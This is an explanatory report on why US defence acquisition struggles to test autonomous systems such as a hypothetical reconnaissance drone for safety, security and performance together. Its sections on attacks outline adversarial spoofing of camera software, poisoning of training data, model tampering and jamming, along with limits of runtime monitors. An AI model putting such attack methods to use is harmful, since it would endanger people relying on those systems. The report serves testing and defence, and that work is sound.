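# Organisational and cultural barriers to integrating dependability testing into military acquisition of autonomous systems

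## What dependability means and who tests for it in US weapons buying

Before a military buys equipment in quantity, it needs to know whether the equipment is safe to handle, hard to hack, reliable and effective. In the United States, separate organisations test for these qualities at different points in acquisition, the process by which the Department of Defense (since 2025 also called the Department of War) specifies, develops, tests, buys and maintains what the armed forces use. This process often lasts more than a decade.

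David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that advises the Pentagon, doubted that this arrangement would suit machines that make their own decisions. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a short research summary from May 2019, Tate wrote that the bodies responsible for safety and security had little connection with system development or other testing. Tate said that bringing all of this work together would be "a major cultural and organizational challenge for defense acquisition", but thought the military could not field serious autonomy quickly without doing so.

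The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored the research. The summary drew on three earlier IDA works: a 2016 framework for licensing autonomous systems, a 2018 conference paper on buying them, and a March 2019 study of the ways an adversary could attack them. These works offer the judgement of experienced insiders. Tate had worked on an independent cost estimate of Future Combat Systems, an Army modernisation program that the Pentagon later cancelled, and David Sparrow, co-author of the 2018 paper, had been science advisor to the Pentagon's director of operational testing. The 2018 paper analyses what autonomy would complicate at each stage of a typical major program. It does not measure how a sample of autonomous programs fared, and in 2018 there were few to measure.

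### Dependability, autonomy and one drone

IDA took the word "dependability" from software engineering. Specialists in safety-critical software for aviation, medicine and civil engineering had found that checking a developer's procedures told them too little about complex products, so they began to ask for an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a product would behave acceptably. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) adopts this approach and uses "dependability" as the generic term for safety, reliability, cybersecurity, operational performance and anything else that users require. A dependable system behaves as its owners intend while it carries out its missions safely, securely, reliably and effectively.

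Such a definition is too loose to test on its own. Tate and colleagues give it structure with the dependability case, which has three parts: a claim about how the system will behave and in what conditions, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects them. Broad claims rest on narrower ones. For example, "the system will not crash into obstacles" depends partly on the system's ability to detect man-made structures in flight. The evidence can include how engineers built the system as well as how it performed in tests.

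According to a result from theoretical computer science, any dependability claim breaks down into claims about what will not happen and claims about what must eventually happen. For a reconnaissance aircraft, "it never touches a power line" is the first kind and "it comes back with pictures of the target" is the second. An aircraft that never leaves its hangar satisfies the first claim but fails the second, so an official who checks only one of them learns little about whether to use the aircraft.

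*Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) bases its definition of autonomy on the loop (observe, orient, decide, act) that Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe human action. It names three functions a machine needs to run its own loop. Perception gathers data and builds a model of the surroundings. Reasoning uses the model to infer things the sensors have not picked up or what other actors intend. Selection identifies the available courses of action and chooses one without direct human instruction. An autopilot that only holds a bearing and an altitude is not autonomous under this definition.

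Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone that receives a target of interest and plans its own reconnaissance flight path. Its perception turns sensor readings into a picture of terrain, obstacles and its own position. Its reasoning might infer that a row of poles carries cables too thin for the camera to see. Its selection compares routes and chooses one. High winds push the drone off its path and make its estimates of air speed and ground speed less accurate, and both errors make a collision with trees, buildings or utility poles more likely. The drone may therefore be dependable in light wind over flat country but not in a gale over a town, which is why the 2016 framework would license a system for stated conditions and widen them as evidence accumulates.

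### From the requirement to Milestone B

Suppose the US Army wants this drone and buys it as a major program. The Army assigns it to a program office, the government team responsible for delivering one system on schedule, within budget and as required. The program manager who leads the office reports to an executive who balances risk, cost, schedule and performance across a portfolio of programs. In its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025, the Department of War promised "portfolio acquisition executives" more power over staff, money and system features. The U.S. Air Force gave its own portfolio executives that title in July 2026.

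An official called the milestone decision authority decides whether the program goes ahead, not the manager or the portfolio executive acting in those roles. *Major Capability Acquisition*, from the Defense Acquisition University, the Pentagon's school for its buyers, calls this official the "sole and final decision authority". The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment fills this role for some of the largest programs, and an official in the service fills it for others.

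The Army first sets requirements for the drone, such as how far it must fly, how long it must stay up and how sharp its pictures must be. Other officials validate the document. They have a veto in effect, since a program cannot pass its main approval point without validated requirements. The Pentagon replaced its long-standing joint process for this work in January 2026, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Prohibitions have a weaker place in the requirements. Tate and Sparrow point out that for most systems the only demands about what the system must not do concern safety and cybersecurity, and that the Pentagon usually leaves these out of the formal performance requirements. It treats them as certifications, which authorities outside the program grant.

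Companies then develop the technology under prototype contracts, building early versions of the drone and producing a preliminary design. The program office manages the contracts and collects whatever test data exist. If the technology looks too immature, the decision authority can hold back the request for proposals for the next phase, which is much more expensive.

That phase starts at Milestone B, the decision that moves a program from maturing technology to engineering a product. DAU's *Milestone B* says that the decision authority approves the program's baseline, which formally establishes the program, and commits money to a specific product, set of suppliers and schedule. The program office must first show that it has adequately reduced the program's risks, including those in technology, engineering, manufacturing and cost, and present a test and evaluation master plan, which sets out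 the planned tests and the decisions each will inform. The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental part of that plan, under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020).

Tate and Sparrow explain that this gate exists because technology development depends on discoveries, which nobody can schedule well. If the Pentagon insists on mature technology at Milestone B, the remaining work should be engineering, whose cost and completion date planners can predict. They doubted that this held for most programs even in 2018.

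The drone's behaviour depends partly on its concept of operations, which describes how soldiers will use it, including who picks the targets, who watches the flight and when a person takes over. Tate and Sparrow note that the concept of operations is usually outside the program manager's responsibility and may be outside the manager's influence.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing runs through the phase after Milestone B, when the contractor completes the design and builds aircraft for testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines this testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) as testing by contractors and government that provides feedback on a system's design before initial production. Tate and Sparrow give it three purposes: to characterise how the system behaves, to diagnose why it misbehaves, and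 to certify that it has reached an interim goal. These purposes need different tests, because a flight that confirms the drone can reach a target 50 kilometres away may reveal nothing about why it clipped a tree on the way back.

The results go to the program manager, who uses them to direct fixes and to check the contractor's work against the contract. Soldiers and operational testers may try the drone at this stage too, in early assessments that the Army's test organisation runs independently. A bad result at this point does not in itself halt the program, but the manager can order a redesign, and the decision authority can refuse to approve production at the next gate, Milestone C. To pass Milestone C, the program needs a stable design and evidence from developmental and early operational tests that the drone meets its requirements.

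The program also needs separate safety and cybersecurity approvals during these years. Before the drone flies in the open air, it needs a safety release for the test range, which Tate and Sparrow describe as a certification in its own right. Tate's 2019 summary names two safety organisations, one for weapons and lasers and another for software, that operate "essentially as certifying bodies". Their members work outside the program office, and the program needs each organisation's approval on one matter. For an armed version of the drone, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also calls for senior officials to review the design before formal development begins.

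The program manager also has safety duties. Together with a representative of the users, the manager decides which environmental, safety and health risks the program must remove or reduce and which it can accept. DAU's *Engineering and Manufacturing Development (EMD) Phase* suggests that outside approvals are a small part of the manager's job. It lists "Complete certifications as appropriate" among more than twenty engineering activities for the phase. The list cannot prove that program offices neglect certification, but it fits Tate's description of certification as a task to finish alongside development, with separate paperwork for a separate audience.

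Once the decision authority approves Milestone C, the contractor starts to build the drone in small numbers, and operational testing follows to determine whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Government testers run the tests with soldiers at the controls, traditionally using aircraft from that first production run. The Army Test and Evaluation Command is in charge of operational testing for the Army and also does developmental testing. The Navy and the Air Force have their own operational test organisations.

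The office of the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office, from here on) oversees operational and live-fire testing independently of the program offices. Live-fire tests assess how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Federal law requires the office to approve the operational test plan of every major program, so it can refuse a plan it considers too thin, but it cannot cancel the drone. Its assessment and the Army testers' results go to the decision authority, who weighs them against cost, schedule and military need before approving or refusing full-rate production. If the authority approves, Army units receive the drone in numbers and the program moves into years of maintenance and upgrades.

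According to Tate and Sparrow, operational testers presume that developmental testing has already established how the system performs across its intended range of conditions, so a few well-chosen missions will be enough. The Pentagon has long wanted the two kinds of testing to overlap more. GAO reports that Pentagon policy emphasises "integrated testing", in which developmental and operational testers share data and planning so that problems surface early and the final test can be smaller. Even where this works, both kinds of testing measure performance, whereas Tate wanted the same body of work to produce safety and security evidence too. The Pentagon's narrower goal has itself been hard to achieve. GAO checked whether eight current weapon programs involved testers early, tested in repeated cycles, gave testers up-to-date digital models and gathered user feedback throughout, and found no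 evidence that they had put these practices into effect.

### The acquisition pathways

The drone has so far followed one of six acquisition routes that the Pentagon set up in 2020. Major capability acquisition takes complex, long-lasting military equipment through the full sequence of milestones. Urgent capability acquisition aims to field equipment in under two years to meet a pressing operational need. The middle tier of acquisition is for programs that can field a working prototype within five years, or start producing proven technology within six months and finish fielding it within five years. The software pathway supports short development cycles with frequent releases, and in March 2025 the secretary of defense made it the preferred route for the software in weapon systems. The other two routes cover business information systems and contracted services, and have little to do with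 weapons.

Most of the money goes through the major and middle-tier pathways. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 major programs and 23 large middle-tier ones, and reports that major programs take more than 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. A program manager with an urgent customer therefore has a reason to prefer a faster pathway.

The choice of pathway also affects who examines the drone. Every pathway requires repeated cybersecurity testing, as GAO notes in the same assessment, but independent review of operational testing is less uniform. Middle-tier programs fall outside the operational test office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reported on another GAO review. Congress has also raised the cost at which a program counts as major, and the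 law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expects this to leave fewer programs under the stricter requirements. A modestly priced drone could therefore reach soldiers without any legal requirement that the office approve its operational test plan.

Managers can also combine pathways if the decision authority agrees. The drone's airframe and sensors might follow the milestones of a major program while its route-planning code went through the software pathway, with new releases every few months. The manager would then have to define how the two pathways fit together. The behaviour that testers most need to judge would depend on work from both, since whether the drone hits a utility pole depends on the sensor, the code and the wind together.

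## Why autonomy ties safety, security and performance together

Separate tests work well for equipment whose safety, security and performance depend on different parts. The encryption on a helicopter's radio has no effect on whether a rotor blade cracks, so separate teams can test them. In the reconnaissance drone, a single chain of software turns camera images into a flight path, and it affects whether the drone hits a power line, whether an enemy can mislead it and whether it returns with pictures. If one team requests a change to that software, the other teams' earlier results may no longer hold.

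### From training soldiers to constraining machines

Tate and Sparrow illustrate the problem with a rifle. Its safety certification covers whether the rifle will explode in the soldier's face, burn the soldier in normal use or fire in a direction other than where the soldier aims. It does not cover whether a soldier will fire at friendly forces, a thief will use the rifle against civilians or someone will wedge it into the hinges of a troop transport. Armies deal with those risks by screening and training people, so the rifle's designers do not have to address them.

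An autonomous weapon chooses some of its own actions, so its designers must do part of the work once done by screening and training human operators. They have to meet negative requirements, which state what the system must not do, such as fire on friendly forces. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same shift in responsibility from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Human operators spend years learning to avoid the risks of their equipment, and the guidebook calls transferring that knowledge to a machine a massive undertaking.

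Negative requirements are harder to demonstrate than positive ones. An examiner can confirm that a skilled marksman can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by watching one do it. No such demonstration can show that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian, and armies do not attempt one. Tate and Sparrow expect that buyers may want convincing evidence that an autonomous system will never shoot a civilian.

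In practice "never" means "with reasonable confidence", but even that standard requires more than a program office's usual risk management. Program offices normally plot identified risks on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and severity, and concentrate on serious ones with something like a 5% chance of happening. Tate and Sparrow argue that for complex autonomy, the office needs evidence that unidentified catastrophic failures are extremely rare, with several zeros after the decimal point in their probability. The evidence also has to persuade people outside the office.

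A prohibition of this kind concerns several test organisations at once. Suppose an armed version of the drone may fire only when its software rates a target as very probably hostile. Raising the threshold protects friendly troops but lets more enemies escape, so the safety testers and the performance testers are measuring two effects of the same setting. The setting is also a security matter, because an enemy who learns which markings the software treats as friendly can paint them on a truck. If the designers respond by giving less weight to the markings, the danger to friendly troops rises again.

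### How many tests would be enough

If the drone's testers list ten factors that could affect its flight, such as wind, light, rain and tree density, and choose five levels of each, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible combinations. At 100 tests a day, every day, the testers would need about 267 years to try each combination once.

Real lists of conditions are longer. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook names nine or ten factors for weather alone, plus terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces. It estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations of conditions.

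Instead of testing every combination, testers can cover combinations of a few factors at a time. *Autonomous Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes such combinatorial methods as uniquely well suited to this enormous range of inputs. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Every flight covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen flights can cover them all. These flights would probably expose a failure that occurs whenever strong wind coincides with poor light. They could easily miss one that also requires wet leaves and a low sun, and they cannot expose a failure that depends on a factor nobody listed.

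Military testers more often rely on design of experiments, a branch of statistics that picks a small number of informative tests and uses them to predict performance in between. Tate and Sparrow explain it with a car tyre. Nobody could test a tyre on every combination of road surface, temperature, moisture and bend, but engineers know which of these matter and the physics tells them how grip varies. The method can cope with a vast number of combinations when four conditions hold:

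- Testers know which factors are important.
- There are not too many important factors.
- Performance changes smoothly between the tested points.
- Testers know in advance where a small change in conditions is likely to cause a sudden change in performance.

Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomous systems will generally fail to meet all four. The autonomy guidebook gives an example of how testers can overlook an important factor. A vehicle's camera software might trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. Testers who varied the distance, angle and lighting of stop signs would see the vehicle stop correctly every time. They would have no reason to vary the colour of nearby shopfronts, so they could miss that a shopfront in that shade would also stop the vehicle.

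The assumption that performance changes smoothly between test conditions is also doubtful. Much of today's perception software consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that engineers adjust automatically using large sets of examples. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A drone that flies well in winds of 10 and 20 knots may therefore fail at 15, and testers have no engineering theory for predicting where such failures will occur.

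Tate (2019), *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, a briefing on test and evaluation, describes a planning tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The tool fits a statistical model to results from simulations of the autonomy software and finds the conditions in which performance changes steeply. It then proposes tests that cover the whole range of conditions but concentrate on those. This can reveal sudden drops in performance that testers did not know about, as long as the simulation includes whatever causes them.

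Pentagon rules still require statistical test design, and the department's autonomy guidebook recommends testing in rounds, with each round using the results of the last. However, its AI and autonomy guidebooks are in tension over comprehensive testing. Such testing is infeasible for many components, according to the AI guidebook from February 2025, but components without a predictive physical model need it at the level of the whole system, according to the autonomy guidebook from September.

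Even a perfect choice of test conditions leaves the question of how many successes support a claim that failure is rare. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the *n* at which a system with failure rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

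Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. To support the claim that the drone breaks a prohibition in fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights, the testers need about 30,000 flights without a violation, which takes 300 days at 100 flights a day. If one violation occurs, they need about 47,000 flights in total. A target of one in a million requires about three million flights without a violation, which would take 82 years at the same rate.

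The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the conditions of use. Thirty thousand flights over the same field on calm days provide almost no evidence of how the drone would perform in a gale over a town. Simulation makes it easy to run large numbers of trials, but the result is a failure rate for the simulated drone. The autonomy guidebook warns that simulations may not capture the complexity of the real world and recommends them as a complement to live tests.

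### What retraining does to earlier results

The formula has a single *p* because it assumes that every trial tests the same system. Machine learning makes that assumption hard to keep. As Tate and Sparrow point out, a system retrained on different data will perform differently, even if the airframe, the sensors and the rest of the code stay the same. If engineers retrain a drone after 30,000 clean flights, those flights are strong evidence about the earlier version, which the Army no longer plans to field.

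Some evidence from the earlier flights still applies to the new version, such as evidence that the battery lasts and the wings stay attached. If the new version behaves like the old one on a large sample of earlier tests, testers have grounds to reuse more of the evidence. How much more is a matter of judgement, because a neural network has no neat boundary between the behaviour an engineer meant to change and the rest.

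After a safety fix to an autonomous system, its performance and security may have to be checked again. If a drone clips branches in fog, for example, the developer might add foggy pictures to the training data and retrain the perception software. The drone may then avoid the branches but also treat thin smoke as a solid obstacle, taking such long detours over a battlefield that it returns too late to be useful. If the pictures came from an outside supplier, someone also has to check that nobody tampered with them. Tate and colleagues warned in 2016 that a change of requirements during development would force a program both to alter the design and to re-establish approvals whose supporting arguments no longer applied.

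The problem is permanent for systems that keep learning after delivery. The autonomy guidebook notes that such systems are not yet widespread, and that any test of one provides only a snapshot. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, a change that may be barely perceptible until a mission takes the vehicle across bare earth. As a system adapts to common situations, it can also lose nearly all its original training, including its training for rare but important situations.

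### Attacks and accidents

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can affect a system. For ordinary military software it consists largely of networks, ports and data links. Tate's May 2019 summary argues that autonomy adds new attack surfaces, because the inputs to each of its technologies, from computer vision to path planning, offer another way to cause bad behaviour. Tate divides the possible attacks into four kinds. Applied to the drone, they might look like this:

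| Kind of attack | What an enemy might do | How the surroundings might cause a similar failure |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming (denying information) | Drown out satellite navigation signals | A steep valley blocks the signals |
| Spoofing (misleading inputs) | Paint a pattern that the camera software misreads | Glare on a wet roof looks like open sky |
| Hacking (unauthorised control) | Send commands through a captured data link | No close equivalent, though a software fault can issue a wrong command |
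| "Mugging" (threatening physical harm) | Fly cheap drones at it until it turns back | A flock of birds forces it off its route |

Tate wrote that, for the purpose of establishing dependability, "the environment might as well be an adversary". A drone's software detects the same loss of signal whether a jammer or a valley causes it. A safety team studying lost signals and a security team studying jamming are therefore examining the same software response, and each could use the other's data.

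The comparison has a limit because an enemy, unlike the weather, searches for weaknesses. A visual pattern that defeats the camera software might appear by chance once in ten million flights, so a zero-failure calculation based on 30,000 flights would almost certainly miss it and the estimated failure rate would stay low. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every vehicle. Safety testers can estimate how often a failure will happen in expected conditions, but security testers must also ask how easily someone could find the failure and cause it on purpose. The two teams need to share data and an understanding of the software, but they still need some different tests.

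In March 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2025), told companies that an attacker could compromise a battlefield AI system by manipulating its sensors, corrupting the data they send, poisoning a training database, altering the model or placing a physical patch in the camera's view. These routes are cyber, electronic, physical and digital, but they all lead to the same AI. DARPA, which was pitching a new program, also told the companies that "Assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems does not exist". This is too sweeping as a description of all testing, since the Pentagon had published its guidebook on testing AI a month earlier. It is more credible as a description of the testing DARPA wanted, which combines these routes in realistic attacks on a system in operational use.

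In an October 2019 briefing, Tate asserted, in Tate's own words "without proof", that separate arguments for safety, security and reliability will be harder and less efficient to make than one unified argument for dependability. Tate's reasons were that the same features make all of these qualities hard to establish, and that the qualities affect one another deep inside the software, where an outside observer cannot see. The fog and smoke example supports this claim for anything that depends on perception, reasoning or selection. The claim is weaker for other hazards, such as a battery that catches fire or a laser that damages eyesight, because these have their own causes and a specialist board can examine each one alone.

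### Why testers need to see inside the system

Tate's summary also gives the example of a system that must not crash into trees. A vehicle that hits one may have:

- failed to see the tree
- seen it but failed to recognise it as a tree
- recognised it but lacked the knowledge that vehicles cannot pass through trees
- known all this but planned a bad path
- chosen to hit the tree in order to avoid something worse.

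The five cases look identical from outside but call for different responses. The vehicle might need a better sensor, more training images, a corrected model of the world or a new path planner. In the fifth case it may need no repair, because a dented bumper is better than an injured pedestrian. A team that guesses wrong can spend months on the sensor when the fault is in the planner.

The cause of the collision also matters for other tests. If the camera missed the tree because of mist, smoke might obscure its view too, and the security testers should know. If the planner chose a path that was too tight, the same fault may be slowing the vehicle on every mission. A safety report that records only the collision leaves out the cause, which both the security and performance testers need.

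Tate therefore wanted instruments that record the system's internal processing as well as its movements. If testers can show that a vehicle avoids trees because it detects them, classifies them correctly and plans around them, they have some reason to expect it to avoid trees in places where they haven't tested it. If it avoided the same trees only because they all stood beside a white fence, its score would be the same, but testers would have much less reason to trust it elsewhere. The October briefing mentions a real case in which researchers analysed which parts of the camera image most influenced PilotNet, a self-steering network from the chip company Nvidia. The road surface had almost no influence on the network, which responded mainly to features that indicated where the road was not. It steered well enough, but an engineer who assumed that it was following the road surface would have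 designed the wrong tests.

Such instruments are hard to build. Tate and Sparrow explain that a record of a neural network's calculations is a long list of weighted sums, which is meaningless until someone works out what the patterns of weights represent. Testers also need a description of correct internal behaviour to compare with the record. On a small drone, the recording equipment can use enough power or computing capacity to change the behaviour under test. Contracts can also be an obstacle, since a supplier may see the instruments as a threat to its trade secrets.

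### Proofs and monitors

Because sampling can cover so little, researchers have looked for methods that do not depend on it alone. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of the system satisfies a stated property for every input the model allows. A successful proof covers all 9,765,625 combinations and trillions more. The Pentagon's AI guidebook recommends formal verification as a complement to physical testing. In runtime monitoring, separate software checks each action against a rule while the system is in use and can intervene if the system is about to break that rule.

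*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used proof software and monitors to check a robotic arm for capturing space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements, including ones on the choice of grasping point, collision avoidance and grip force, and checked them first in simulation and then on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the team had introduced deliberately. Proofs about a model apply to the real machine only as far as the model matches it, and in the physical trials some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation ran up against the limits of the hardware.

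Monitors need testing as well. Tate and colleagues cite a fault in the Boeing 787's equipment for broadcasting its position to other aircraft. Developers had a check for misaligned data packets and built it into the aircraft's software so that it could correct the misalignment itself. This correction was meant to improve reliability, but they set no standard for how it should behave and did not track it during testing. As a result, it hid the problem from the people responsible for finding it, and the developers did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

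These methods have made progress since Tate wrote. Farrell and colleagues describe another project, which verified both the neural networks that interpret an underwater vehicle's sonar images and parts of the control loop around them. Overall, however, they judged in June 2026 that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved. They find that designs built from explicit symbols and rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned designs usually scale better to complicated tasks. A program for a drone that must cope with any town in any weather will therefore tend to use learned software, which is harder to verify.

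### Which systems ordinary testing can handle

A sceptical program manager could reply that most military automation is nothing like this. Many machines do one narrow job by fixed rules, and engineers have tested such machines for decades. Pentagon guidance partly supports this view. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI classes programs that follow human-written, human-readable procedures as "just software", for which standard software testing is enough. The department's autonomy guidebook excludes automatic systems without complex rules.

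The objection is valid but limited, and Tate accepts it. The October briefing sets aside what counts as autonomy and lists five features that make behaviour hard to predict: a vast number of possible conditions, abrupt changes in response, internal workings that people cannot interpret, behaviour that changes over time, and emergent behaviour. Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of parts and is hard to foresee from any one of them, as when drivers who are each behaving normally cause gridlock. Tate states that an autonomous system with none of these features poses no new problem for testers.

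Systems that look alike can differ in these features. A drone that follows points entered by a soldier, keeps to a fixed height and returns home when it loses its signal has only a few modes, and testers can work through them. If the manufacturer adds a neural network to detect obstacles, some of the drone's workings become uninterpretable and its responses can change abruptly. If the Army then flies twenty of these drones together, each adjusting its path to avoid the others, emergent behaviour becomes possible too. The autonomy guidebook covers systems that run on complex human-written rules as well as learned ones, and notes that large, complicated programs can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even without machine learning.

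Systems with little autonomy can still be hard to make dependable. Tate and Sparrow recall that engineers found it fairly easy to build simple early autopilots, but much harder to devise a way for pilots to work with them without occasionally crashing an aircraft. Tate's briefing asserts that a machine that teams with people in real time needs a more sophisticated argument for its dependability than a fully autonomous one. This is a judgement and would not hold for every pairing of person and machine, but it does mean that a program office cannot avoid the problem simply by keeping a soldier at the controls. If the drone hands over to its operator when the wind becomes too strong, testers have to find out whether the operator notices in time, and whether an enemy could trigger the handover at will.

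## Separate approvals for safety, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons policy

Different Pentagon officials handle system safety, cybersecurity and autonomous weapons policy under separate rules, but one failure can involve all three. If an armed version of the drone hands control back to its operator at the wrong moment, someone may die by accident, an enemy may have triggered the handover, and nobody may have been in control of the weapon for a few seconds.

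### System safety

US military programs manage safety under MIL-STD-882E, a standard the Pentagon issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the amended text to compare military and civilian ideas of risk.

Engineers start by listing hazards, the conditions that could lead to an accident. They rate how severe and how likely each accident would be, and the two ratings together give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. The worst accidents, which the standard calls catastrophic, include any that kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more. The engineers then try to reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design and only as a last resort through warnings and training. An official has to accept any remaining risk. The program manager can accept a medium or low risk, but a serious one goes to the executive above the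 manager and a high one to the service's top acquisition official.

The likelihood rating is hard to apply to software. On the standard's sample scale, a catastrophic hazard drops from serious to medium only when its probability falls below one in a million. Demonstrating that for the drone would take about three million accident-free flights. Under the standard, engineers also rate how much control the software has, because nobody can look up the failure rate of new code. Software gets the top rating if it controls dangerous hardware and nobody could step in to prevent an accident. If an error in such software could kill someone, the acquisition program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. These checks suit hand-written code better than a neural network, whose code reveals little about how it will behave.

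Weapons also go before specialist boards. The Navy has a Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and a separate panel for software safety. The program submits its hazard analyses and test results, and the reviewers issue findings and recommend whether it may proceed to the next step, such as a live firing. Tate described organisations of this kind as certifying bodies. Their objections can delay a program, but what Braun and colleagues call the procuring authority formally decides whether to accept a risk.

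Braun and colleagues also note that "safety" in the military standards refers to harm that designers and operators did not intend. Deliberate enemy interference is hard to account for under that definition, because a jammer can make a rare loss of satellite navigation routine. Braun and colleagues say safety engineering must include malicious action, both physical and digital.

### Cybersecurity authorisation

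The drone's software also needs an authorisation to operate, the government's formal acceptance of a system's cybersecurity risk. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an imaginary drone swarm through the process. The program office rates how sensitive the system's information is and selects security controls from a catalogue of more than 1,000, of which several hundred usually apply to a military system. The contractor puts the controls in place and uploads evidence, assessors check it, and a senior "authorising official" decides whether to accept the risk.

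The authorising official answers to the Pentagon's chief information officer, not to the under secretary in charge of acquisition. An authorisation lasts up to three years. It covers a particular system in a particular mission, so another service may want its own. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, with differing procedures and paperwork.

Carroll looked for official data on how long these approvals take and found none. The available figures are anecdotal, but they suggest long waits. One program from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, encountered an official with a backlog of more than a year. A cybersecurity assessment firm found timelines of up to 36 months across 20 projects.

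The cybersecurity rules have changed less since 2025 than the announcements suggest. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced a new five-phase construct for managing cybersecurity risk. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, the acting chief information officer had pushed to replace the old Risk Management Framework. However, the official chart, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches each new phase to steps of the old framework, including authorisation. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, kept by the Pentagon-sponsored information centre CSIAC, records no replacement for the framework's governing instruction up to August 2026.

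*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, requires software platforms to produce machine-readable evidence, such as lists of components, build records and security scans. Authorising officials must accept this standard evidence from one another instead of repeating assessments. The instruction covers software embedded in weapons, but exempts software developed with research and prototype money until that software enters acquisition or operational use. The drone's camera software could therefore be developed before these requirements apply.

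The authorisation process is hard to apply to learned behaviour. In Carroll's example, the assessor has never worked with AI and wants some documents that cannot be produced because of how the model works. The engineers spend weeks translating between the assessor's requirements and the way the model works. Even a thorough check of passwords, networks and software components would not show whether a painted pattern can fool the camera.

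### Senior review of autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 applies to the armed drone but not to its unarmed reconnaissance version. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. Unless exempt, such a weapon needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt.

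The program has to explain how people will exercise judgement over the use of force, how it will test the weapon and how the design limits failures. Lawyers also review the weapon. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide programs through them, but no major new limits on development. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it.

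The directive also requires regression tests if a developer alters the weapon after initial operational testing. These tests repeat earlier checks to see whether the change has broken anything. Testers must confirm that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states, meaning new modes of behaviour or new ways of moving between them. This works well for a program with modes such as "search", "track" and "return home", but a retrained neural network may keep the same modes and enter "track" for different objects.

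A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those already approved, but people can disagree about which differences are substantial.

As written, the autonomous weapons policy approval comes closest to covering dependability as a whole. The 2012 text that FAS quotes lists human error, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks together as causes of failure. But the senior officials review the weapon at only two points, and they rely on evidence that other offices have gathered for other purposes.

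A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to be public as of early December. Senator Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that adversaries could deliberately cause incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, so his question about weapons policy raised a concern that involves both safety and security.

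### One retrained model and three reviews

The following example is hypothetical, and its durations are invented. An armed drone fails a performance test because its camera software misses vehicles under camouflage nets. The developers add pictures of netted vehicles to the training data, some of them from an outside supplier, and retrain the model. The software now finds the vehicles, and nothing else on the drone has changed.

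The safety engineers reopen their hazard analysis because the new model might mistake a friendly truck under its own camouflage net for a target. The cybersecurity office asks where the training pictures came from and whether anyone could tamper with the new model in transit to the drone. The officials responsible for autonomous weapons policy want regression tests to show that the drone still holds its fire when a target's identification is uncertain. They must also decide whether the change is large enough to require another senior review.

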